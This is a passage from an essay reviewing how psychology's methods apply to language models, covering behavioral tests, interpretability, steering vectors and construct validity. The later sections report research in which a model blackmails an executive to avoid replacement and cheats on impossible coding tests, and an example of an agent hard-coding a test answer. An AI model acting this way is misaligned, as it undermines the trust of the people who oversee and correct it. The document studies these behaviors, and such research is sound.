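| Combines every number it finds | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Works out which numbers matter | Right | Right | Right |

The wrong answers help too. If the model answers $27, it has probably added the books to the $12.

In Konigsberg's notation, the mechanisms that remain after three tests are those that belong to all of M(*o*₁), M(*o*₂) and M(*o*₃). A thousand similar problems barely shrink this set, because the same mechanisms can solve all of them. A researcher can shrink it much more by choosing a few problems on which the mechanisms should give different answers. Even then, more than one mechanism may always remain, as Anderson proved for mental images.

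Konigsberg says that researchers who alter problems in this way have moved beyond the behavioral framework. But they still see only inputs and outputs, and he had said that every test limited to those has the same flaw, so his claims contradict each other. His complaint makes more sense as an objection to scoring answers without comparing explanations of them.

His own best example from psychology is a behavioral experiment. In 1960 George Sperling flashed a grid of 12 letters for a twentieth of a second. People could usually name only four or five. But if a tone immediately afterwards signaled which row to report, they could name nearly all of its letters, so they must briefly have had access to the whole grid. The advantage shrank as he delayed the tone. Sperling could therefore rule out two possibilities using only what people reported. If they had no brief visual memory, the tone shouldn't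 have helped at any delay, and if that memory were permanent, it should have helped at every delay.

Harvard Magazine's *Studying ChatGPT Like a Psychologist* (2024) gives an equally simple example with a language model. GPT-4 could decode text with every letter shifted 13 places along the alphabet ("hello" becomes "uryyb") but not text with every letter shifted 12 places ("tqxxa"). A reliable general procedure for shifting letters would work for both, so GPT-4 didn't have one.

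The same uncertainty about mechanisms weakens confident claims that a model isn't thinking. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, point out that calling models "just next-token predictors" needs justification too. A model's answers alone, right or wrong, can't show whether it reasoned or only matched patterns.

### Konigsberg's four reforms

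Konigsberg wants researchers to change four things:

1. They should separate a score, such as 86 percent on MMLU (a test of 57 academic subjects), from a claim about an unobserved ability, such as "broad language understanding", and support each with its own evidence.
2. They should collect evidence about process by examining a model's internals, disabling parts of it, altering its inputs or testing whether it can use what it learned in a new field.
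3. They should work out what each possible mechanism predicts, then design tests on which the predictions differ.
4. They should follow how an ability develops during training, instead of testing only the finished model.

The third is the most useful, although his illustration of it seems wrong. He expects a memorizer to do well on problems with familiar content and an unfamiliar structure, but it should fail them because the familiar content would lead it to recall the answer to a different problem. The fourth is less reliable than it sounds. He lists a U-shaped learning curve, in which performance gets worse before it recovers, as a sign of genuine learning, but Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network had such a curve only because its training data changed suddenly.

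Konigsberg concedes that the parallel with psychology is imperfect, because nobody has established that a model's computations count as reasoning. He also accepts that behavioral tests are enough for an engineer who will use a system only in the conditions she tested, and that everyone else still needs them.

### More behavioral tests

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, start from the same problem and ask for more behavioral testing, especially of AI agents, which take many actions in a row. Suppose two coding agents each have to repair a function that identifies leap years, and the developer's tests use 1900, 2023 and 2024. One agent writes the general rule, while the other makes the function answer "yes" for 2024 and "no" for every other year. Both functions pass, but a researcher could tell them apart by testing 2028, which only the first gets right, or by reading the agents'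 edits.

They define the problem using two agents that get the same score but differ in some property, such as robustness, so the score doesn't identify that property. A behavioral test is a further measurement that differs whenever the property differs. This standard is hard to meet because nobody can check every possible agent. In practice, a test distinguishes only between strategies someone has thought of.

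A robotics example shows how much such a test can reveal. In 2023 Antonin Raffin and colleagues compared trained walking programs with a simple one that repeats a fixed rhythm. The programs scored similarly on the usual benchmarks. When the sensors became noisy, the trained programs did much worse, while the simple one kept walking because it didn't use them.

Cherep and colleagues think that looking only at inputs and outputs limits what researchers can understand, and they don't defend behaviorism. They think behavioral tests can find patterns for others to explain by examining a model's internals. In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) also recommend behavioral experiments as a way to go beyond benchmark scores and learn about a model's computations. Hagendorff told Scientific American that human minds are black boxes too, and that psychologists are well equipped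 to study them.

A radical behaviorist can accept that many mechanisms produce the same behavior but reach the opposite conclusion to Konigsberg's. Following Skinner's argument about the middle link, the behaviorist could say that researchers can skip the mechanism and study the training. Skipping it would work if the mechanisms gave the same answer to every possible question. But the two leap-year programs agree on the tested years and disagree on others, so a user needs to know which one she has before she relies on it. She may not be able to find out from the training history, because the same rewards could have produced either program.

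### Controls borrowed from work on animals and infants

Several cognitive scientists accept behavioral evidence but insist on controls for other ways a model could get the right answer. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a talk at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, takes its framing from the developmental psychologist Michael Frank. He compares testing language models to testing young children, whose minds are also unfamiliar to the adults who study them.

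Mitchell's first example is Clever Hans, a German horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A commission decided in 1904 that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been stopping when he saw tiny changes in the questioner's expression. Pfungst refuted a claim about Hans's mind by changing what the horse could see and recording its taps.

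Her second example shows that one control rarely settles a question. In 2007 researchers reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped a climber up a hill to one that pushed it down. Five years later another group noticed that the climber had bounced only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the pushing scenes, the infants preferred the puppet that pushed. The original team replied with new experiments, and in 2024 a study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

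Ivanova (2023), in *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology*, lists 14 recommendations of this kind and shows why they matter with the Winograd Schema Challenge. A typical question is what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small." Changing "small" to "large" changes the answer from the suitcase to the trophy. By 2020 language models answered over 90 percent of the questions correctly. Then Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed either the words "trophy" and "suitcase" or the whole first half of the sentence. Nobody could work out the answer from what was left, but the models still chose the expected word more often than chance. Ivanova concludes that their success came from flaws in the test rather than deep knowledge of the world. The control shows that word associations raised the scores, but not that they account for the full 90 percent.

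Mitchell and Martha Lewis changed the problems instead. GPT-3 did well on puzzles such as "If abc becomes abd, what should pqrs become?" Mitchell and Lewis then specified an alphabet with some letters reordered, or with symbols in place of letters. People solved the new puzzles about as well as the old ones, but the GPT models tested did substantially worse. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) describes the same pattern in false-belief tests like Maxi's, which some models passed until researchers reworded or translated them.

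Models must be compared with people, because people fail more often than researchers expect. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested people on everyday problems such as "Ali is facing Chicago. Ali turns right. Chicago is BLANK Ali." They did badly on some kinds of problem, and they were moderately consistent when they retried the problems they had failed, so the errors weren't all carelessness. A model's failure on such a problem therefore doesn't show that it thinks differently from a person. Frank and Jennifer Hu also found that some small models assigned higher probabilities to grammatical sentences but did poorly when asked to judge them, so a failure may come from the form of the question.

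Researchers can also compare people and models on questions that have no correct answer. In *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), people chose between pairs of made-up words. They split evenly on some pairs, while about 95 percent made the same choice on others. The words had no established meaning, so their form must have guided people's choices. The models showed little sensitivity to form, which is evidence that they use a different process.

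### Scores, dispositions, traits and mechanisms

Whether a study repeats a behaviorist error depends on what the researcher claims. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) illustrates this with the output "I am anxious." Only describing what a model writes after certain prompts requires much less evidence than claiming that the model is anxious.

Published claims about models range from test scores alone to descriptions of internal mechanisms. *Humanizing LLMs* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveys psychological tests of models and lists high agreeableness and low neuroticism among the traits of GPT models. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) discusses experiments that traced how Claude writes a rhyming couplet.

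| Claim | Published example | When it would repeat a behaviorist error |
|---|---|---|
| Score | GPT-4 gets 86 percent on MMLU | If "understanding" comes to mean nothing more than the score |
| Disposition | In experiments by Cherep and colleagues, shopping agents reacted far more strongly than people to prices, ratings and nudges | If the tendency is then used to explain the choices that it summarizes |
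| Trait | GPT models are highly agreeable, in Dong and colleagues' survey | If agreeableness is whatever the questionnaire measures |
| Mechanism | Claude represents a rhyme word before writing it, in the work Friedman and Duede discuss | It wouldn't, since it explains output by an internal state |

The shopping result is good behavioral science. The experimenters changed one feature of a web page at a time, such as the price or rating, so they could tell what made the agent choose differently without having to say anything about what it wanted.

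The questionnaire result is much weaker. Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 ("agree") to every statement it sees. If all ten statements describe an agreeable person, it averages 4 and looks very agreeable. If five of them describe a disagreeable person, the researcher reverses those answers by subtracting them from 6, and the average falls to 3 even though the model has behaved identically. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) found that models' scores on one scale, which included items about feeling overwhelmed, correlated at 0.44 to 0.64 with a general tendency to agree. Its estimates for individual items also depended on their wording, correlating at 0.54 with new estimates from the same text but at only 0.39 with estimates from paraphrases.

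A model's consistent answers may not reflect stable traits or values. The *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared models with human survey data. One model, Scout, repeated its answers more consistently than people did, but it also agreed more often than they did with statements that describe opposite personalities. On a test of values, people gave the same answer to paraphrased questions about 85 percent of the time, while eight of the nine models did so every time. A psychologist might take perfect consistency in a person as a sign of very firm values, but in a model it may show only a lack of ordinary human variation.

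Defining agreeableness as the questionnaire score is like treating Boring's slogan about intelligence as a complete definition. A researcher who infers a hidden trait from the score makes a different mistake, because she proposes an inner cause, which behaviorists refused to do, but doesn't test it. Most of the overconfident claims that Konigsberg criticizes involve this second mistake. To support her claim, the researcher would need to show that the trait predicts what the model does outside the questionnaire, but *Strangers to Themselves* found that models' descriptions of themselves predict their behavior poorly.

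The rhyme experiments depart furthest from behaviorism, but behavior still matters to the psychological conclusion. Such internal features can represent a word at least ten tokens before it appears. Another philosopher, Williams, asked whether such a state is an intention. He noticed that a model heading for "hat" also keeps its line compatible with "cat", and took this as a lack of commitment. Friedman and Duede reply that people who intend something often keep a second plan open too. They would decide between these readings by watching what the model does when its circumstances change.

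## If every part of a system can be inspected, is the system understood?

Someone can record every component of a machine and still not know which components work together or what job they do. Konigsberg wants AI researchers to look past a language model's answers to its internals, and anyone with the model's weights can do so. Some biologists and neuroscientists have tested how far that kind of access would take them by applying their own methods to machines that engineers already understand.

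### The broken radio

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik worried that his field was understanding less as it published more. It was producing about 10,000 papers a year on how cells destroy themselves. A teacher had advised him to test a method on a problem with a known solution, so he imagined biologists trying to repair a transistor radio with about a hundred components.

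His biologists buy a large supply of working radios, sort the parts by shape and color, and then remove parts one at a time. One of them finds that removing a certain wire stops the music, and names the long metal rod connected to it the "Most Important Component." A rival laboratory shows that some radios play without the rod but need a graphite object, which it names the "Really Important Component." The two sides argue until somebody finds the switch that selects between the two components.

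In the end they have a complete catalog of the parts, the connections and what happens when each part is missing. The catalog lets them replace a burnt-out part, but it doesn't help if the radio is silent because several adjustable parts are out of tune, since those parts and their connections look normal. Lazebnik thought an engineer would fix such a radio because a circuit diagram gives each part's electrical value and shows familiar groups of parts, such as an amplifier. He said his own radio was still broken, partly because he had lost its diagram.

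A neural network is harder to diagnose by inspection than the radio, because nearly everything in it is adjustable. When a model gives bad answers, none of its weights is visibly damaged the way a burnt radio component is.

### Three games on one chip

Jonas and Kording (2017) actually carried out a similar test in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*. They chose the MOS 6502, a chip that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari game console. The Visual6502 project had already photographed the chip and mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors. The resulting simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at every moment.

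Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviors, and simulated the first ten seconds of each. In the experiment closest to a study of brain damage, they held one transistor at a time "on" and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
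| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

Jamming some transistors stopped only *Donkey Kong*, and jamming others stopped only *Space Invaders*. This is a double dissociation, the pattern that psychologists found in the memory patients Henry Molaison and K.F. The chip does not have separate parts for separate games, though the usual reading of a double dissociation would suggest that it does. Its transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. Suppose one transistor carries a 1 from the fourth binary digit to the fifth when the chip adds two numbers. If only *Donkey Kong* needs that carry before it shows its first picture, jamming the transistor stops only *Donkey Kong*. A fourth game that needed the carry would fail too, and *Space Invaders* might fail a minute later.

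Even a correct conclusion about where a function is located may explain little about how it works. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* imagines a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, picks out the few that can't display video, and finds damage to the video card in all of them. She is right that a computer needs the card to show a picture, but she doesn't know how the card produces one.

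Jonas and Kording also tried other standard methods of neuroscience:

| Method | Result | What engineers know about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their wiring | Several "types", including one that stores data | There is only one physical type |
| Compare each transistor's switching rate with the brightness of the latest pixel (a tuning curve) | A few transistors strongly "prefer" some brightness | None of the five examples was directly related to brightness |
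| Correlate the activity of 64 transistors | Weak links between pairs, strong coordination across the group | Very simple interactions produced this brain-like pattern |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those of a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Some true influences, some wrong or missing | In one game the method missed an influence that certainly exists |
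| Summarize all 3,510 transistors with six signals (dimension reduction) | Signals that match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | Both are real, but neither explains how the chip processes information |

Dimension reduction came closest to finding something important. But the researchers recognized the clock because they could compare their six signals with 25 known ones. Someone unfamiliar with the chip would have found the same six signals without knowing what they were.

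Engineering students learn that such a chip is organized as a hierarchy in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders belong to a unit that carries out instructions. None of the methods recovered this hierarchy.

### A worm's wiring diagram

The worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, is a real case of this kind. John White and colleagues published a wiring diagram of its nervous system in 1986. Forty years later, researchers still can't predict a worm's behavior from the diagram alone.

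The chip's wiring diagram was more useful because it made a perfect simulation possible. Jonas and Kording point out that every transistor turns its inputs into an output in a known and reliable way. Neurons vary much more, and a map of their connections leaves out what each one does with the signals it receives. Researchers know exactly what every unit in a language model does with its inputs, as they do with the chip, so the chip is a better warning about language models than the worm, which shows the limits of wiring diagrams.

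### Was the test fair?

Neuroscientists disagreed about the chip study. *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, in Science News, describes a workshop where some of the audience told Jonas they had thought of the same idea years before, and others accused him of attacking a straw man.

Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison between the chip and the brain "provocative, but misleading". Brains, unlike chips, don't do the same thing every time. They have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and they change as they learn, so they have no separate software. They also evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip. Sejnowski therefore saw no reason to expect methods that suit one to work on the other.

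He is right that a method could fail on a chip and work on a brain. Averaging over a region makes more sense if neighboring neurons have related functions. But most of the differences should have made the chip easier to analyze. It has one kind of component and no randomness, and the researchers could jam any transistor without another taking over its function. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, thought the study expressed what most thoughtful people in the field already believed.

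Another objection is that Jonas and Kording applied their methods without a hypothesis. They largely accept this. They write that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them, and that the lesions would have meant more if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running. With the same access to the chip, a researcher who suspected it contained an adder could make it add many pairs of numbers, look for wires that always match the digits of the sum, and predict which sums will come out wrong when she jams a particular transistor.

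Research on the Othello network went this way. A linear probe could recover the board state well once Neel Nanda's team looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Studying language models also avoids an obstacle that neuroscientists face. It is very hard to find a task that engages only one process in a brain, but a researcher can give a model any prompt, as often as she likes.

### What is exact, and what isn't

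Being able to inspect every part of a language model doesn't amount to understanding it. A researcher with the model's weights knows their exact values, can record every activation, and can change a single number and run the model again with the same random choices. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) cites an observation by Peiran Gao and Surya Ganguli that we can simulate artificial networks completely, yet most machine-learning researchers would readily accept that we don't understand them.

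She doesn't know which units to describe. Single neurons are a poor choice because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. This apparently happens because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Many researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many neurons that stand for something recognizable, such as Texas. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a much larger set of units, with only a few active at a time. For a layer with 1,000 activations, it might have 64,000 units and use 32 of them for each word.

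The researcher also chooses the level of description. She can describe one step of a computation as "the model retrieves Texas" or as the combined effect of dozens of features, some about Texan law and some about Texan cities. The first description is easier to follow but leaves more out.

### Thousands of explanations for one rule

Anderson proved that different theories of mental images can predict the same behavior, and he thought that examining the brain would show which was right. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt that looking inside a system settles such questions in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained tiny networks on simple logical rules and searched for every explanation that met the usual standards of interpretability research.

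Their main example is "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to compute it:

| Inputs | At least one | Not both | First only | Second only | Exclusive or |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two procedures can both determine whether exactly one of two inputs is true. The first checks whether at least one input is true and whether they are not both true, then requires both conditions to hold. The second checks whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is, then requires either condition to hold. The procedures always produce the same output through different intermediate steps.

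The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits, parts of the network that still follow the rule perfectly when the rest is removed. On average, each circuit allowed about 536 consistent ways to assign a logical step to each neuron, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

They then worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate procedures and looking for places in the network where each might be running. To test a match, they replaced an internal state with the state from a different input and checked whether the output changed as the procedure predicted. Researchers used the same kind of test to show that Eve had taken Beth's place in a family tree. Both procedures passed this test perfectly, in 159 different arrangements.

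Widening the hidden layers made the problem worse. The median number of circuit explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 as the width rose from two neurons to five. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts overstate the difficulty for a psychologist. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same procedure in different neurons, and for many purposes the location doesn't matter. A circuit that works alone may not be the one the whole network relies on, so they suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. The rule also has only four basic inputs, so an experimenter soon runs out of new ones, but an experimenter studying a language model can always look for a prompt on which two explanations disagree. Training a network on several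 rules at once also reduced the number of explanations, and language models learn a great many tasks.

Still, the result shows that more than one explanation can get a perfect score on an intervention test. Anyone who thinks this problem disappears in large models has to show why.

### Features in networks that learned nothing

A feature can look meaningful even if training didn't produce it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied sparse autoencoders to Pythia, a family of open language models, and to copies of them with random weights, which can't do anything useful.

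To score each feature, another language model read passages in which the feature was active and wrote a description of it. The model then used that description to judge which words were correctly marked in new passages. In the smallest networks, features from random copies scored lower than features from the trained model. In the largest, with 6.9 billion weights, they scored about the same.

The likely reason is that the text itself has structure. Even a random network turns the word "cat" into much the same numbers each time, so a feature can respond to "cat" and be described accurately. When the researchers gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared, scores fell almost to chance.

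The features did differ in the range of words they responded to. In the random networks, they mostly responded to one word or a handful of words, in early and late layers alike. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range, as one would expect if they stood for something more abstract. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder has found something real in a trained model, but they don't claim that it finds nothing real. They recommend comparing every result with one from a random network, the same precaution as training a probe on random labels.

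### A satisfying account for a quarter of the prompts

The best-known attempt to trace whole computations in a commercial model is Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with a method that Anthropic's companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains in more detail:

1. They train a replacement model, in which 30 million features stand in for the neurons in part of each layer.
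2. They run it on one prompt and add a correction wherever its activations differ from the original's. Nobody can interpret these corrections.
3. They draw a graph of which features influenced which others, remove the minor ones and group the rest by hand.
4. They test the graph by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Dallas" led to "Texas" in the graph, and "Texas" and "capital" together led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". The model also had a shortcut parallel to these two steps. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel routes for almost every prompt, so sometimes two explanations of an answer are both correct.

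"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from these successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The estimate is also the researchers' own judgment, about an old model and an early version of the method.

This matters most when researchers look for something dangerous and don't find it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a harmful hidden goal, and that the method would find such a goal in a quarter of cases where it exists and never raise a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to 7.7 percent (0.075 / 0.975). Lindsey and colleagues likewise say that a failed search should change our minds very little.

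They also defend starting without a hypothesis, because a network may develop mechanisms that nobody would guess, and they expect guessing to get harder as models improve. They use the graph only to produce hypotheses, and they label and group the features before measuring what the interventions do. The similar approach that failed on the chip had no such second stage.

Later work improves on some of this. *ADAG* (2026) notes that Arora and colleagues found a very similar two-step circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that outsiders can examine. It also automates the grouping and labeling previously done by hand. But it tests the procedure on the state capitals, one of the best-understood cases, so it doesn't show that researchers can now explain more than a quarter of prompts. Its automatic descriptions also need the kind of control that Heap's group recommends.

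*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) draws a larger conclusion from one of the original graphs. Claude had read about a pregnant woman with abdominal pain, a headache and nausea, and suggested asking about visual disturbances. The graph indicated that Claude reached this suggestion through a likely diagnosis, preeclampsia, and not through a superficial association between words. The paper acknowledges that such graphs are approximate, but when researchers suppressed the features for preeclampsia, Claude suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits its second choice of diagnosis, a disorder of the bile system. They suppressed the features in the original model, so the result doesn't depend on how accurate the replacement model is.

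### Predicting, repairing and rebuilding

People who disagree about whether a system is understood often apply different tests. The least demanding is prediction and control. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which an explanation is good enough if it correctly predicts what the system will do and how to change it, even if another explanation does so equally well. The Texas explanation passes this test for the states that the researchers swapped in. A stricter version would use cities and states that the researchers hadn't used to find the explanation.

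Lazebnik preferred to test understanding by repair. For a language model, this test is too easy unless the repair follows from the explanation, because developers can often train a fault away without knowing its cause. One of Anthropic's findings would allow a fair test. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. In one case, the model recognized a researcher's name and credited that person with a paper written by others. If suppression of these features caused the mistake, strengthening them when the model recognizes a name but has little information about the person's work should prevent such mistakes without making it refuse questions it can answer.

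The most demanding test of understanding is to rebuild the function from the explanation. Granger (2017), in *How Brains Are Built*, quotes the physicist Richard Feynman: "If I cannot build it, I do not understand it." Training a language model doesn't pass this test, because the training process, rather than the developer, produces most of the model's mechanism. Copying the weights doesn't pass it either. Jonas and Kording describe a version for single parts, in which someone understands a part if they can replace it with an artificial one that does the same job.

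For the state capitals, a researcher could write a short program that looks up the state for each city, and replace the features that normally supply "Texas" in the model with the program's output. If the model's answers stayed the same on hundreds of new cities, including the ones it gets wrong, she would have explained that step. A program that was always right would fail this test wherever the model makes a mistake. A program with only the two steps would also fail on any question that the model answers by its shortcut.

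## What can a model's internals add to a psychological claim about it?

Researchers can find a state in a model's internals that its text doesn't show, and by changing that state they can show that it affects what the model does. But they still have to decide what to call it. They usually take the name from behavior, so a claim about internals can rest on the same judgments as a questionnaire score unless they have another way to test whether the name fits.

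### From examples to a direction

Suppose researchers want to find flattery inside a model. As in the earlier example with four film reviews, they compare average activations, this time for replies in which they told the model to flatter the user and replies in which they told it to answer plainly. In a made-up layer with three activations, the flattering replies average (4, 1, 4) and the plain ones (1, 1, 1). The difference, (3, 0, 3), becomes the "flattery direction". To check it, they add it to the activations during a new reply:

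(1, 2, 0) + (3, 0, 3) = (4, 2, 3)

If the model now flatters more, they keep the name. Researchers call this kind of intervention steering.

This procedure uses behavior twice, first to select examples of a trait and then to test the resulting direction. *Persona Matters* (2026), for example, counted a reply as an example of a trait only if another model scored it at least 50 out of 100 for showing that trait. Researchers then usually have a model score the steered replies too. If they stop there, "flattery direction" means only "a direction that raises the flattery score". That is an operational definition of the kind Bridgman's followers wanted, even though it refers to the model's activations.

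The score doesn't even pick out a single direction. Suppose the third activation tracks the length of a reply, because the flattering replies happened to be longer, and later layers ignore it. Adding (3, 0, 0) would then produce exactly as much flattery as adding (3, 0, 3). The choice matters, though, if the researchers want to monitor the model. To get a reading, they multiply each activation by the matching number in the direction and add the results:

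| Reply | Activations | Reading with (3, 0, 3) | Reading with (3, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and flattering | (4, 1, 1) | 15 | 12 |
| Long and blunt | (1, 1, 4) | 15 | 3 |

The first direction can't tell a short flattering reply from a long blunt one, although it passed the steering test.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a general version of this for small changes. Anything that later layers do not use can be added to a direction without changing the output. They also extracted a sentiment direction from Llama 3.1 8B with each of two methods. The two directions were more than 120 degrees apart, yet the sentiment of the resulting texts differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This result is weaker evidence than the proof, because the texts would also have been similar if neither direction had much effect.

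### What makes a label more than a name

Psychologists had a similar problem with personality tests, since nobody had an unquestionable measure of anxiety to check a new anxiety test against. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained how evidence could still support such a test. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is supposed to measure.

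They imagined a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure academic ambition or proneness to anxiety. Suppose the scores also correlate at 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers and at 0.55 with how much painful shocks disrupt the students' thinking, but hardly correlate with social class or career aims. Of the two explanations, only anxiety would account for the whole pattern.

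Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to observations. A construct gets its meaning from its place in this network and is supported when the network correctly predicts something new. A flattery direction would need links to measures other than the score that produced it. It should predict behavior in settings unlike the original prompts, and researchers should be able to separate it from length, politeness and general agreement. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends this approach for tests of language models but acknowledges that building a network for something as complex as reasoning is hard.

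The approach also explains why researchers can start from behavior. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with how hot things felt. But thermometers gave more regular results, such as nearly constant melting points, and physicists later explained why mercury expands. People could then trust a thermometer over their sense of touch when the two disagreed. Researchers could likewise come to trust an internal direction over the judge that chose its examples, but only after the direction had predicted things that the judge's scores could not.

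### Traits that can be turned up

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The method needs only a plain-language description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers can use the direction to monitor the trait, or subtract it to suppress the trait.

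Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied the method to 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They steered each model at increasing strengths and had gpt-oss-20b score the replies from 0 to 100. They called a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 without steering and steering added no more than 10 points. They called it "steerable" if it scored below 70 without steering and steering added at least 10 points.

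In Qwen3-8B, 16 of 19 general traits, such as sarcasm and sycophancy, were steerable, though behavior alone would have suggested that those 16 were weak or absent. Steering shows that a model can be made to express a trait, but not that it is disposed to. A small gain from steering also doesn't show that a natural trait's direction is unimportant, because a trait that already scores 95 can gain only 5 points. To test whether that direction matters, researchers would have to subtract it.

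A researcher could easily claim too much from an experiment on the trait "evil." The unmodified gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil examples, so there were no examples to average, as the usual method requires. Zeng and colleagues instead took a direction from a fine-tuned copy of the model and added it to the original, which then expressed the trait, though some refusals remained in its written reasoning. A researcher who used only prompts would have missed this. The experiment shows that the original model responds to the direction, but because the direction came from an altered model, it doesn't show that the original had an evil disposition.

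Personality directions also tend to separate constructs poorly. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites two studies of the Big Five, the personality traits that psychologists most often measure. One found that the trait directions work well as probes but less well for steering, and the other found that the directions aren't independent. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that directions for opposite traits are nearly opposite. This is reassuring but weak evidence, since prompts that ask for opposite behavior would probably produce the same pattern whether or not the model has anything like a personality.

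### Desperation without desperate words

The best case for studying a model's internals comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The Anthropic researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They then removed patterns that were also common in neutral conversations.

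The researchers also tested the directions outside the stories. The "afraid" direction was active when a user wrote that someone was breaking into their apartment. They then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64. The more an activity activated the "blissful" direction, the more the model tended to prefer it (a correlation of 0.71). When the researchers steered the model with 35 of the directions, those that had correlated more strongly with preference tended to change it more.

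They then used the directions in settings very different from the stories. In one, a version of the blackmail scenario, Claude was an email assistant about to be replaced. They used an early version of the model because the released one too often recognized the scenario as a test. The early version blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of runs. Adding the "desperate" direction at 5 percent of the activations' usual size raised the rate to 72 percent, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero.

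In another setting, Claude had to write programs for tests that were impossible to pass legitimately. It could admit that it had failed or cheat, for instance by writing code that worked only for the examples in the tests. As the researchers moved from subtracting the "desperate" direction to adding it, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 percent to about 70 percent. Yet a transcript they published from a steered run shows no sign of desperation, so someone who had only that transcript would have had no reason to connect the cheating with an emotion.

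The name "desperate" has better support than most. The direction came from stories but also predicted behavior in coding. It is more specific than a direction for unpleasant feelings, because adding the "sad" direction made blackmail less common, as adding "happy" did. But it might represent urgency, since it was also active when Claude noticed that it had used much of its allowance of text before finishing a task. A researcher could test this with situations that are urgent but hopeful, such as the last minute of a race the model's character is winning.

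The directions mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whether it belongs to Claude, the user or a character in a story, so the results don't show that Claude was in a desperate mood. Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a probe to detect a speaker's lasting emotional state. It did well on most of their test dialogues, but the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content. They conclude that the model represents emotion concepts that influence its behavior, and leave open whether it feels anything.

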